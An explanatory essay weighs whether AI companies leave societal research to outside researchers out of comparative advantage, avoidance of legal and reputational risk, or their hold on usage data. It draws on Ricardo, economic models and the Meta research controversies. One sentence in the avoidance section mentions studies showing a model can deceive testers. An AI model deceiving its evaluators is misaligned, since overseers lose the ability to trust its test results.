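# Do AI companies leave topics to outside researchers because of comparative advantage?

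## The claim and the economics behind it

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also publish research about them. Much of it concerns model testing and alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. They publish less about how their products affect jobs, politics and public services. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities and found that company research increasingly concentrates on models before release (pre-deployment research) rather than on what they do once people and organizations use them (deployment-stage research).

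One explanation for the tilt is that companies and outside researchers divide the work. Companies have the frontier models (the most capable models at a given time, trained with very large computing resources), so they study the questions that require them. Outside researchers, who don't work for the company whose systems they study, take society, the economy and governance. If this is right, a company is no more at fault for publishing little on unemployment than a hospital is for publishing little on housing policy.

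Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, made a similar argument when he left the company in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the "opportunity costs" of staying had become very high and that "some kinds of policy research are better done externally", though he thought this was less often true of safety and security work. He also wrote that the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him and that he wanted to be less biased. His account supports the division of labour but suggests that efficiency is not its only cause.

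In AI research, universities used to do the basic science and firms turned it into products. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* describes how a few companies eroded this division of labour. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of basic research at Google in 2017 and went almost straight into products. The newer claim is that companies and outside researchers divide the work by subject instead.

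### The parties and the data

Researchers' incentives differ by institution. *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah and colleagues, 2025) describes these differences in a neighbouring field, trust and safety, which studies how people abuse the internet to harm others. Company researchers mostly serve the business. Managers set their agendas, confidentiality agreements bind them, and employers discourage them from publishing findings that might hurt reputation or profits. University researchers build careers on publication and can study one question for years, even a controversial one, but they often lack data. Government researchers work to legal mandates and political calendars, and they look for findings that officials can act on. Nonprofits and think tanks depend on donors, grants and press coverage, and they are often the first to take up harms that others have overlooked.

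Much of the dispute is about usage data, meaning any record of how people use an AI product, from single conversations to summary statistics. The most detailed kind is the deployment log, the stored record of a deployed system's inputs, outputs and actions. For a coding assistant, the log would include the user's request, the code the system wrote and the commands it ran. Strauss and colleagues say that only companies hold these logs, along with safety incident reports and internal evaluation results.

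Aggregate access gives outsiders less detail. They get grouped results that the company has computed, but they can't see the underlying conversations. The next level is statistics that a company publishes for everyone, such as the Anthropic Economic Index, a series on how people use Anthropic's model Claude and what that may mean for work. Researchers can also get data without the company through data donation, in which users choose to share their own conversation histories.

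The questions a researcher can answer depend on how detailed the data are. An economist can use a count of medical conversations to learn how common that use is, but a doctor can't use it to judge whether the advice was sound. It also matters whose conversations the data cover. Strauss and colleagues point out that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for analysing conversations, included people who used the company's app but left out businesses that reached the model through its programming interface.

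### From Ricardo to research budgets

In 1776 Adam Smith explained trade by absolute advantage, the ability to produce more of something than another party from the same resources. AI companies have this advantage in research that depends on computing power. Stanford HAI's *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (2024) puts their computing power at more than 1,000 times that of universities and says no university can build a frontier system on par with industry. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) at a time.

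A party that is better at everything can still gain by leaving some of the work to others. David Ricardo showed this in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817) with an example in which England needs 100 men for a year to make a unit of cloth and 120 to make a unit of wine, while Portugal needs 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine. Portugal is better at both, but it still gains by importing cloth. The 90 men who would make the cloth in Portugal could instead make 90/80, or 1.125, units of wine, while the 100 men who make it in England could make only 100/120, or about 0.83. If the two countries swap one unit for one, Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 men rather than 90, and England gets its wine for the work of 100 rather than 120.

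Ricardo stated the theory in terms of labour, and the economist Gottfried Haberler later restated it in terms of opportunity cost, the other work a party gives up to do a task. A party has a comparative advantage in a task if it can do the task at a lower opportunity cost than another party, even if the other party is better at it. Applied to research, specialization means leaving a topic to others because their opportunity cost is lower.

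In an invented example of how this would work for AI, a company and a university have the same budget and could spend it as follows.

| | If it does only alignment | If it does only societal research | What one societal study costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 10 results | 5 studies | 2 alignment results |
| University | 1 result | 2 studies | 0.5 alignment results |

The company has the absolute advantage in both columns. The university produces fewer societal studies than the company, but it has the comparative advantage in them because it gives up less other work for each one.

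If the company and the university each split their budget evenly between alignment and societal research, together they produce 5.5 alignment results and 3.5 societal studies. If the university instead does only societal research, it produces 2 studies. The company then needs to produce only 1.5 to keep the total at 3.5, which takes 30% of its budget and leaves enough for 7 alignment results. Together they produce 1.5 more alignment results and the same number of societal studies, with the same total budget.

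The company may still have reason to do some societal research. If it stops completely, the total becomes 10 alignment results and 2 societal studies, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much people want the 1.5 studies that are lost. Comparative advantage implies that the university should take up societal research first, and that the company should join in once the university has no capacity left and people still want more. Outside researchers' capacity therefore matters. Brookings notes that Google spent roughly $1.5 billion on its laboratory DeepMind in 2019, about as much as all US federal agencies spent or planned to spend on AI in 2021. A budget gap doesn't change the opportunity cost of each study, but it limits how many studies outsiders can do.

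The table also gives every study the same value, whoever wrote it. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) stresses how much companies gain from their deployment data and talent, but some of the experts interviewed for it doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research. If readers place less trust in a company's research on its own product, a university may even have the absolute advantage in producing studies that people believe.

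Ricardo thought his result held between countries because capital and workers tend to stay at home. He wrote that if they moved freely, it would be better to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. Researchers do move between universities and companies. According to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025), the share of AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rather than academia rose from 41% in 2011 to 71% in 2022. Social scientists have begun to move too. When Anthropic launched its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, in 2026, its founding hires included the economist Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia. A company that can hire the university's economists can change the numbers in the table, so a comparative advantage that holds today may not hold in five years.

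### Two conditions: inputs and payment

Even when opportunity costs favour dividing the labour, the division works only if each side has the inputs for its share. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) model research output as depending on knowledge, skills, materials, equipment and effort, and they allow an organization to borrow what it lacks from a partner. A company has nearly all of these in-house for alignment research. For societal research, the skills are often at a university, while the company holds an important material, usage data. Portugal could make wine without England's permission, but an economist who wants to know what people do with a chatbot may well need the company's permission to use its data. Without it, the university's output could fall from two studies to almost none.

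How serious this is depends on the topic. A legal scholar writing about liability can work from statutes and court cases. For research that needs company records, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) favours "clean rooms", controlled settings for work with sensitive data, with independent boards rather than the companies deciding who gets in. Anthropic's (2026) position fits badly with any simple split between company and outside research. The company had long argued that safety research requires close contact with frontier systems, and now says the same logic applies to research on AI's impacts on security, the economy and society.

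Someone must also pay for the research that companies leave to others. England pays for its wine with cloth, but anyone can read a published study of AI and employment for free, so hardly anyone has a commercial reason to fund it. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* makes a similar point about basic AI research. It finds the market poorly suited to supporting ideas without a direct financial incentive, and looks to the federal government instead. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) think that universities should in principle take on the questions too speculative or long-term for shareholders, but that they increasingly lack the resources.

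AI companies sometimes pay for outside research. Anthropic has offered grants of $10,000 to $50,000 for empirical research on AI's economic impacts, with findings due within six months. A grant of that size can pay for an assistant or a dataset, but not for a research group that follows workers for ten years.

### Three questions that people run together

Critics and defenders of the companies often fail to separate whether companies neglect a topic, whether everyone neglects it, and why. For example, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found no paper by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024 on multi-agent safety, which concerns the risks that arise when AI systems interact. Academic and civil society researchers were already exploring the topic. The companies may also have worked on it but kept the work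 private for commercial or security reasons.

Companies and universities both publish little on some other topics. Strauss and colleagues estimate that a group of high-stakes subjects, including persuasion, misinformation and medical use, accounts for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Where outside researchers have not taken up a topic that companies left, the division of labour has failed to cover it, whatever the companies' motives.

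Motive is the hardest of these to establish, because a topic goes unstudied whether a company specializes in other work or avoids the topic for fear that the findings could harm its revenue, reputation or legal position. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders discusses a case that Jasmine Sun reported in the New York Times in 2026. Anonymous sources told Sun that Chris Lehane, a lobbyist at OpenAI, had killed or sidelined several internal studies, including one on the gender gap in ChatGPT use. Lehane said on the record that the company wanted "applied physics, not theoretical physics". According to Saunders, Anthropic researchers were meanwhile working on a version of the gender study, so not every company neglected the topic. The reported facts are consistent with either a preference for practical work or a wish to avoid bad publicity. Comparative advantage fits them less well, since OpenAI held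 the usage data and already had the capacity to do the work.

There are three competing explanations for why AI companies leave societal topics to outside researchers. The specialization position is that outsiders can do the work at a lower opportunity cost. The avoidance position is that companies avoid these topics because the findings could lose them money, damage their reputation or lead to lawsuits. The inseparability position is that companies can't hand societal research to outsiders as a separate job, because it depends on data that only the companies hold.

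## The argument that companies rightly specialize

Defenders of the present division of labour point out that only a few organizations can train a frontier model, and that few people know how to make one behave well. Thousands of economists, political scientists and lawyers could study AI's effects on society, and nearly all of them work outside AI companies. If a company moves its alignment researchers to studying unemployment, it gives up work that few others can do for work that many could. It may also duplicate a study that a university has already started, and the public would probably trust the university's version more.

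Some academics accept much of this argument. Chesterman and Loy argue that universities "should not — indeed cannot — compete at the technological frontier". They want universities to judge the quality of research, track where data and findings came from, and act as a counterweight to private interests. But they propose this role as a way of coping with the concentration of AI research in a few firms, which they see as a threat to academic authority.

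### Who has the models and the computing power

Industry produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to AI Index figures that Chesterman and Loy cite. This dominance is recent. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and counted as large those in the top quarter of their period for computing power. Academic laboratories built about 65% of the large models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams with only industry researchers built around 81%.

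Much of the reason for this specialization is cost. Less than a decade before 2025, a handful of GPUs was enough to train a language model. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* estimates that training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. Adam Gleave, founder of the research organization FAR.AI, told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support that".

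Using the models has become expensive too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's use of AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, at $2,400 a day in October 2026, which would come to $600,000 over 250 working days. These figures are based on customer prices, so OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, but an outsider without free credits would have to pay those prices for the same help.

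Expensive agents give companies a comparative advantage in alignment only if the agents speed up alignment work more than social research, which they could also speed up. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes gains on well-specified tasks and complaints from OpenAI staff about the agents' research judgment. If agents help more with running experiments on models than with work such as interviewing people who have lost their jobs, they strengthen the case for specialization.

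Academics seem to move towards work that needs less equipment. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the 25 largest subfields of machine learning from 2012 to 2021. Where terms such as "GPU" became 10% more common in a subfield's abstracts, the share of papers by academic-only teams fell by 1.73%. Specialization would produce this pattern, but the data cover only machine learning, so they can't show whether any academics who left topics that need a lot of computing power began studying employment or elections instead.

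The divide between rich companies and poor universities is also less sharp than the totals suggest. Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 computer science papers to estimate how the rise of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, changed who published after 2012. They estimated that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each major AI conference than they would have without it, and the top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. Transformer reports that some company employees say they have little more access to models than academics do.

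Outsiders can also study models that companies release. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of papers on BERT and related models at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. The case for leaving technical work to companies is therefore strongest for the newest models, which outsiders can't download.

### Scarce researchers, trust and expertise

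Duplicated work is a real problem when there are few researchers. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a model compute. Transformer reports that language researchers are frustrated with newcomers to this field, who tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. But those newcomers rarely take part in mainstream academic conferences, so the remedy may be better communication rather than a stricter division of topics.

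Some duplication is useful. In October 2026, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to The Rundown AI. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, but a study of how AI affects wages depends on choices about data and methods, so the best check on it may be a second team that makes different choices.

In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one commenter suggested that academics have "a comparative advantage at solving sufficiently defined problems", while the forum's community is better at choosing problems and giving grants. Another replied that mechanistic interpretability had been well defined for years, yet researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. A further reply cited SHAP and LIME, two methods from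 academia for explaining a model's predictions.

Track records like these are evidence of absolute advantage. To establish comparative advantage, the commenters would need to estimate what each group would have produced if it had worked on something else, and none of them tried. The argument about companies has the same weakness. Its supporters can list what the companies own, but comparative advantage depends on what the companies would give up by working on other topics.

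Trust is a better reason to want outsiders to study some questions. Chesterman and Loy attribute academic authority to peer review, open methods and independence from political and commercial power. If a company found that its chatbot did no harm to teenagers, many people would doubt the result however good the study was.

However, this argument applies to safety research as well as societal research. Whether a model is safe to release is also a question about the company's product, and the company could gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer. If independence matters for the study of teenagers, it also matters for safety testing, and some of that work should move outside the company too. Distrust of company studies also doesn't give a company any reason to keep its data to itself.

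The remaining factor is expertise. Companies can hire economists and lawyers, as Anthropic did with Korinek, but they may have to pay them a lot, and some won't join for any salary. There is an economic model of this reluctance and what it implies about where research should happen.

### Freedom, wages and the stage of a project

Economists usually justify public funding for research by pointing out that firms can't capture the full value of basic ideas, because others copy them. *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) shows that universities can be a better place for some research even if a firm could own every idea.

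In their model, one idea, such as a possible drug, goes through a series of stages, and every stage must succeed before anyone earns anything. At each stage a scientist can do practical work, which moves the idea forward with probability p, or follow some other interest, which cannot move it forward. Scientists learn which they prefer only after seeing the idea, and they prefer the practical work with probability α. Having to do the work they like less costs them z, measured in money.

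A university lets its scientists choose what to work on. They will work there for R, the wage they could earn in another profession, but they choose the practical work only a fraction α of the time. A firm makes them do the practical work every time. Scientists expect this and ask for extra pay of (1 − α)z, where z is the extra pay they need to do the practical work when they would have chosen something else. The firm can't avoid this extra pay by promising them freedom, because it would gain by breaking the promise once they had started. University administrators don't share in any profits, so they have little reason to interfere with the scientists' choices.

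At the last stage, with a product worth V in sight, one scientist produces the following.

| | Wage | Chance of success | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | R | αp | αpV − R |
| Firm | R + (1 − α)z | p | pV − R − (1 − α)z |

The firm does better when pV is greater than z. The same condition applies to an earlier stage, except that V becomes the value of reaching the next stage. That value is lower because later stages cost money and may fail.

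Suppose z is $100,000 and each stage has an even chance of success. If success brings in $10 million, pV is $5 million, which is more than z, so the work belongs in a firm. If success brings only the chance to try a further stage, and that chance is worth $150,000, pV is $75,000, which is less than z, so the work belongs in a university. A project should therefore start in a university and move to a firm when the payoff is close enough. Aghion and colleagues prove that it should never move back, even if some stages are much harder than others.

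Moving a project from universities to a firm too early lowers its chance of success. In one of their examples, a project has eight stages, and the best plan keeps the first three in universities, which gives it a 7.8% chance of success. If a firm takes over after the first stage, the chance drops to 4.4%, because the firm pays higher wages and hires only about two scientists for the second stage. They set the university wage at zero, which exaggerates the difference.

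Firms also neglect side branches of research. An idea might lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff and a more basic one five stages away. The basic project can be worth more at university wages and still lose money at a firm's wages. The firm then puts everyone on the applied project.

The best evidence for the wage gap comes from a 2004 study by Scott Stern, which compared several job offers made to the same biology PhDs. Aghion and colleagues put the gap at roughly 20–30% of salary. They add that comparing offers leaves out scientists who would refuse to work for a firm at any wage, whom only a university can employ. This supports the argument about expertise, since a political scientist who wants to choose their own questions may never apply to an AI company.

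### What carries over to AI

Companies have tightened control as products came closer, which fits the model. In an extension of the model, managers spend more effort directing scientists when the payoff is near. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that there had still been "space for people who wanted to pursue research" without a commercial use, but that insulation from commercial pressure had probably changed since then.

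It also gives a reason to do much societal research in universities. Making a model follow instructions improves a product the company is about to sell. A ten-year study of how AI changes the work of nurses leads to no product, so a firm gains little from directing the researchers, and a university can employ them for less.

Equipment is a bigger problem for the analogy. In Aghion and colleagues' economic model, universities and firms differ only in freedom, pay and whether they publish. In AI, even early and speculative work may need a frontier model. Their example is a scientist who costs $100,000 a year in a university and $200,000 in a firm. The median OpenAI researcher's agent use comes to $600,000 a year, six times that difference. When computing costs this much more than a university saves on salary, the saving is a weaker reason to put a project there.

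Deployment-stage research also reverses the model's order, in which ideas start in universities and end as products. Research on what a product does to its users can begin only once the product exists, and by then the most useful records are inside the firm. The firm would have to transfer them back to a university, and the model leaves out that kind of transfer. Aghion and colleagues assume that firms can't sell side branches of their research back to universities at anything near their full value, partly because firms and universities know different things and partly because each university would wait for another to pay.

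The model also applies to duplicated work. Hiring a second scientist adds nothing if the two always succeed or fail together. But if each scientist has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%. Whether a company and a university waste effort by studying the same question therefore depends on how similar their methods are. An economist with survey data and a company with chat records are likely to make different mistakes, so the case against duplication is weak in that case.

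Finally, freedom doesn't guarantee that anyone will take up the topics that companies leave. University researchers choose topics that interest them and that carry prestige in their field. If economists find some question about AI dull, a university can't order them to answer it.

### Where the companies draw the line

Google DeepMind has come close to stating the specialization argument for itself. Its 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sorts the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work) into misuse by people, misalignment, mistakes, and structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organizations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The paper covers misuse and misalignment but leaves out structural risks, on the grounds that each may need its own approach and that AI developers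 are poorly placed to deal with them, since these risks often call for new norms or institutions.

That is a reasonable way to limit a technical paper, and it doesn't mean that the company as a whole ignores structural risks. But as a defence of specialization, it doesn't distinguish fixing a problem from studying it. Google DeepMind can't set up unemployment insurance, but it may be well placed to measure which tasks people have stopped doing themselves.

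In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued for keeping safety research close to frontier models. It said that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, so researchers can't make much progress on them with small models. It also said that some safety methods work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. A weak model would do this badly, so testing the method on one would reveal little about whether it works.

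These are good reasons for a company to do alignment research, but not to leave societal research to others. *Core Views* lists societal impacts among Anthropic's own research areas, and by 2026 the company was justifying more of that work with the same argument about access. Another leading company describes a boundary like the one in the specialization argument, at least for a technical paper, but Anthropic does both kinds of research in-house.

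### Research without a market price

In Ricardo's example, prices lead merchants to trade according to comparative advantage. Research on the harms of AI has no such price. A company that chooses its topics for profit will compare what each study earns, which may be only weakly related to the study's value to the public.

The invented company from the previous section gives up 2 alignment results for each societal study, while the university gives up only 0.5. Suppose a question needs company records, and without them the university could complete only 0.1 studies with the budget that would otherwise produce 1 alignment result. The university now gives up 10 alignment results for each study, so the company has the comparative advantage in studying that question. But if alignment results help sell the product and societal studies earn nothing, the company will do only alignment in both cases.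 Its choice is therefore not evidence that the division of labour is efficient.

This is a serious objection, because it applies even to a company with nothing to hide. Chesterman and Loy make a similar point about rare diseases and languages with little digital text. Companies sometimes work on these problems, but such projects are harder to justify internally than ones that make money.

The price problem extends beyond societal research. Besiroglu and colleagues list work that industry may underprovide and that public computing programmes could support. Besides models for public health and climate change, the list includes interpretability and AI safety, which the specialization argument assigns to the companies. A company gains from making its model reliable enough to sell, but it doesn't get the full benefit of preventing a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

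Defenders of specialization can reply that a foundation or a government can fund the outside research. If one of them pays an economist to study AI and wages, the company can stay with alignment without the topic going unstudied. The model by Aghion and colleagues also relies on outside money, since universities can take on early research only if somebody pays the researchers.

Philanthropy already provides some of that money. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on what it calls "navigating transformative AI", according to Transformer, which the foundation also funds. That would pay for about 340 people to use agents as much as the median OpenAI researcher does for a year, not counting salaries.

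The reply works only if the money goes to the topics that companies leave to outside researchers. According to Transformer, donors worried about catastrophic risks from AI fund most of the safety nonprofits. Their grants may therefore add to work on alignment and testing, where the companies are already active, and do less for research on wages or public services.

The form of the grant also matters. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, one commenter suspected that a university given money for a professorship in AI safety would spend it on whatever its professors were already doing and relabel that work as AI safety. The commenter thought a grant for a particular project was easier to judge on its merits. A funder trying to fill a gap would therefore choose the neglected question first and then find someone to answer it, which takes away some of the freedom that makes university researchers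 cheaper to hire.

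## The argument that companies avoid inconvenient topics

Critics point out that AI companies often publish least on the topics where a bad result would hurt them most. If a company shows that its model can deceive testers, it makes a case for more safety research, which it already does. If it shows that heavy users of the model lose skills or jobs, plaintiffs and legislators can use that against it, and it may not want to pay for a remedy. On this view, opportunity cost is a poor excuse, because a company that spends billions of dollars could hire a dozen sociologists without taking anyone off alignment research.

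A company can avoid an inconvenient topic without anyone ordering a cover-up. A lawyer who wants fewer damaging records, a communications manager who wants fewer bad headlines and a researcher who wants to publish can each act sensibly, and the topic can go unstudied as a result.

### What a finding can cost

The legal risk is the easiest to document because of the court cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. More than a decade ago, Meta hired social scientists to study how its services affected users. Vanian (2026), in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety*, describes how that work became a liability. Brian Boland, a former executive who testified in two trials, said that the internal findings seemed to contradict Meta's public account of itself. In one of those trials, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for enabling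 child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The evidence included internal documents and testimony from former employees, according to The Next Web (2026).

*Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that Meta's recent penalties and settlements had reached $42 billion by October 2026. A settlement with US states over teenagers' mental health accounts for $17 billion. The other $25 billion is a penalty over Facebook's privacy practices, though legal experts expect an appeal to reduce it. AI companies may be more exposed to lawsuits than Meta was. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, but legal experts say it doesn't cover AI models, which produce their own content. Olson expects records of internal warnings and testing to influence judges and juries.

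Free information can make a decision-maker worse off if a court can later find out what they knew. Normally it can't, because they can ignore it. In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its chatbot harms some teenagers. If it does and the company keeps selling it unchanged, lawsuits will cost $1 billion, or $3 billion if the company's records show that it knew. A study would settle the question at almost no cost. The company's expected costs are as follows.

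| | No study | Study |
|---|---|---|
| A fix costs $0.5 billion | $200 million | $100 million |
| A fix costs $2 billion | $200 million | $400 million |
| A fix costs $2 billion, and courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge | $600 million | $400 million |

Legal risk gives companies a reason to avoid only some bad news. Studying a problem saves a company money if the fix is cheap, but the company does better not to know if the fix would cost more than the lawsuits it would face by staying ignorant. A company should be glad to look for a security flaw that it can patch in a week, but reluctant to study whether the features that keep people talking to its chatbot also harm them.

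The last row depends on the courts and how they treat deliberate ignorance. In *The Unknowers* (2019), the sociologist Linsey McGoey traces the "Ostrich Instruction", a legal name for deliberate ignorance, back to the 1860s, but argues that many people at the top still escape blame by saying they didn't know.

Six current and former Meta employees allege in Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple Company Whistleblowers Expose Meta for Repeatedly Covering Up Dangers to Kids* (2025) that Meta deleted or doctored research on children's safety, and that it told researchers to stop asking about harm because it wanted people to use its virtual reality products more. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, describes a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide and bullying. The researchers said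 that legal department monitors routinely changed or stopped work on teenagers' safety.

Meta disputes this. A spokesperson called the disclosure a "predetermined and false narrative". Sattizahn (2025), one of the six, answered that it rested on sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta also said, in a statement quoted by Savage (2025), that its lawyers had long worked with research teams and that their advice was not controversial. The whistleblowers have some separate support from newly unredacted court documents, which indicate that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study social media's effect on teenagers' health, according to Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt*.

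This evidence all concerns social media and virtual reality, so it suggests what a technology company might do but doesn't show what AI laboratories have done. The National CIO Review's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that companies may examine harm less openly if their studies become liabilities, but that is a prediction.

Fear of regulation is harder to document. The closest evidence is in Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), which scores 21 laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 on how well they cover different risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic risks. Google DeepMind's equivalent scored 2.3 and 0.0. Franklin argues that the companies ignore risks where they are "part of the problem", such as job losses and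 the concentration of market power.

However, all 21 documents show the same tilt, averaging 1.04 for alignment and 0.30 for economic risks. They include the EU's AI Act, whose drafters had no chatbot revenue to protect. Franklin's other explanation, that people write rules for risks they already have the tools to handle, fits both groups better. The scores are also one person's judgments, and they measure policies rather than research.

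### Publication review and the projects nobody starts

A company's control over publication can also affect what its researchers choose to study. Transformer reports that around 2022, companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI began restricting what staff could publish and post online, as they turned their research into products.

In the same article, published in December 2025, a former OpenAI employee recalls an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigour. The former employee said this affected which projects people took on, because someone who expected a refusal would ask, "Why would I pour all this time into it?" A former researcher quoted in the article said OpenAI set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good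 AI will be than for claims about its downsides.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this. The former employee asked for anonymity, fearing professional retaliation. Transformer doesn't name the former researcher either, and the two could be the same person. The article doesn't identify any paper that reviewers stopped or softened, and it includes no reply from OpenAI. Without a paper or a date, outsiders can't check whether the reviewers objected to a sound result or a weak one.

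Some former OpenAI staff have made related complaints under their own names. Brundage cited limits on publishing as one reason he left, and others have objected to how the company handles its economic research. These accounts make the anonymous testimony more believable, but they don't show how often review changes a researcher's choice of topic.

Even the company's own approval rate might not reveal that. Suppose a researcher can write a paper worth 10 points to their career, with a 90% chance of approval, or a riskier one worth 15 points, with a 50% chance. The expected values are 9 and 7.5, so the researcher writes the safer paper. If everyone does the same, the riskier papers never reach the reviewers, who approve 90% of what they see and can truthfully say that they rarely block anything.

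A lower bar for publishing good news makes this worse for societal research. A researcher starting a study of AI and loneliness can't know how it will come out, and has to allow for the chance that the result will be bad and months of work will go unpublished.

University researchers censor themselves too. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) reports on interviews that the sociologist Joanna Kempner and others held with 41 researchers at prestigious American universities in 2002 and 2003. Formal rules explained only part of what the researchers avoided. More often they followed unwritten rules, learned when a colleague's work got into trouble and became a "cautionary tale". One researcher avoided experiments on primates for fear of animal rights activists. Alcohol researchers said they wanted to test whether alcoholics could learn to drink in moderation, but that the success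 of Alcoholics Anonymous in promoting lifelong abstinence had made the idea taboo.

Kempner chose the fields to show the range of such experiences, so we can't infer from the interviews how common they are. But the interviews do make the OpenAI account more plausible. Managers can fire company researchers, so if professors drop projects because of activists who lack that power, company researchers may well drop projects because of their managers.

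### Undone science and strategic ignorance

Sociologists call research that is missing in this way "undone science". Frickel and colleagues define it as research "left unfunded, incomplete, or generally ignored" that social movements or civil society groups often think deserves more work. David Hess, a co-author, had earlier applied the idea to missing knowledge that could help such groups challenge a powerful industry or government. Frickel and colleagues argue that research tends to follow the interests of elites, because it is expensive and elites set the agendas of both public and private funders. They stress that this is "only a tendency", since funders differ, elites disagree among themselves, and researchers can do some projects without a grant.

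In a dispute over chlorinated chemicals around the Great Lakes, regulators and industry wanted to judge each chemical separately. Environmental groups replied that nobody could test tens of thousands of chlorinated substances one by one, and that regulators should treat them as a class. The rule about what counted as evidence therefore determined which research got done. Something similar could happen with AI. If a company's duty is to test each model before release, nobody has the job of studying how ten years of chatbot use affects schools.

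People can also disagree about whether a topic is undone science. In another of the cases, some British breast cancer activists wanted more research on environmental causes, while most supported the genetic research that scientists already favoured. Critics who say that AI companies neglect employment are likewise claiming that the topic matters, as well as that research on it is missing.

Undone science can arise without anyone wanting to hide anything, whereas strategic ignorance involves someone who benefits from a gap in knowledge and uses it. In *The logic of strategic ignorance*, McGoey (2012) argues that not knowing can help institutions obtain resources and deny liability after a crisis. McGoey uses the example of Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure, and finds that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often competed over who could claim to know least about whether drugs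 were safe and effective.

In an interview with New Humanist, McGoey contrasts her use of the term with that of psychologists and behavioural economists, who mean a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts. An AI executive who never reads about teenagers and chatbots would fit the psychologists' meaning, while McGoey's would cover a company that declines to study the subject and then tells legislators that there is no evidence of harm. To show that a company had done this, a critic would need some sign that it chose to avoid the question, such as an email or a rejected proposal.

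### What sponsors did in medicine, food and tobacco

Researchers have more evidence about older industries because they have studied them for decades. By September 2017 there were at least 36 empirical studies of whether industry sponsorship affects research agendas. Nineteen compared the topics of studies by funder and showed that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Seven analysed internal documents and described how companies had reshaped whole fields by promoting topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The other ten surveyed or interviewed researchers, who were generally aware that sponsorship could influence their priorities.

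The nineteen comparisons each looked at a single point in time, so they can't distinguish a sponsor that changes what scientists study from one that pays scientists who were already studying what it likes. A company with nothing to hide would also prefer research on products it can sell. The seven document studies are better evidence of avoidance because they show what companies were trying to do, but such documents are rare. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, on industry research into secondhand smoke, says scholars can examine the tobacco companies' methods only because millions of pages of internal records became public. No AI company has opened its records on that scale.

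Results from the food industry are mixed. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a study of research projects that food companies sponsored. About 40% of the projects dealt with lack of physical activity as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10% with highly processed food. That looks like an attempt to shift blame, although we can't tell from the percentages alone how often other funders chose the same topics.

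Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017), in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, compared the topics of 121 studies of nutrition and obesity and found no significant difference between industry and other funders. But only about ten of the studies (8.3%) disclosed food industry money, so the comparison could have missed even a large difference. Around half of all the studies looked at highly processed food. If only two of the ten industry studies had done so, chance alone would produce a number that low about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance.

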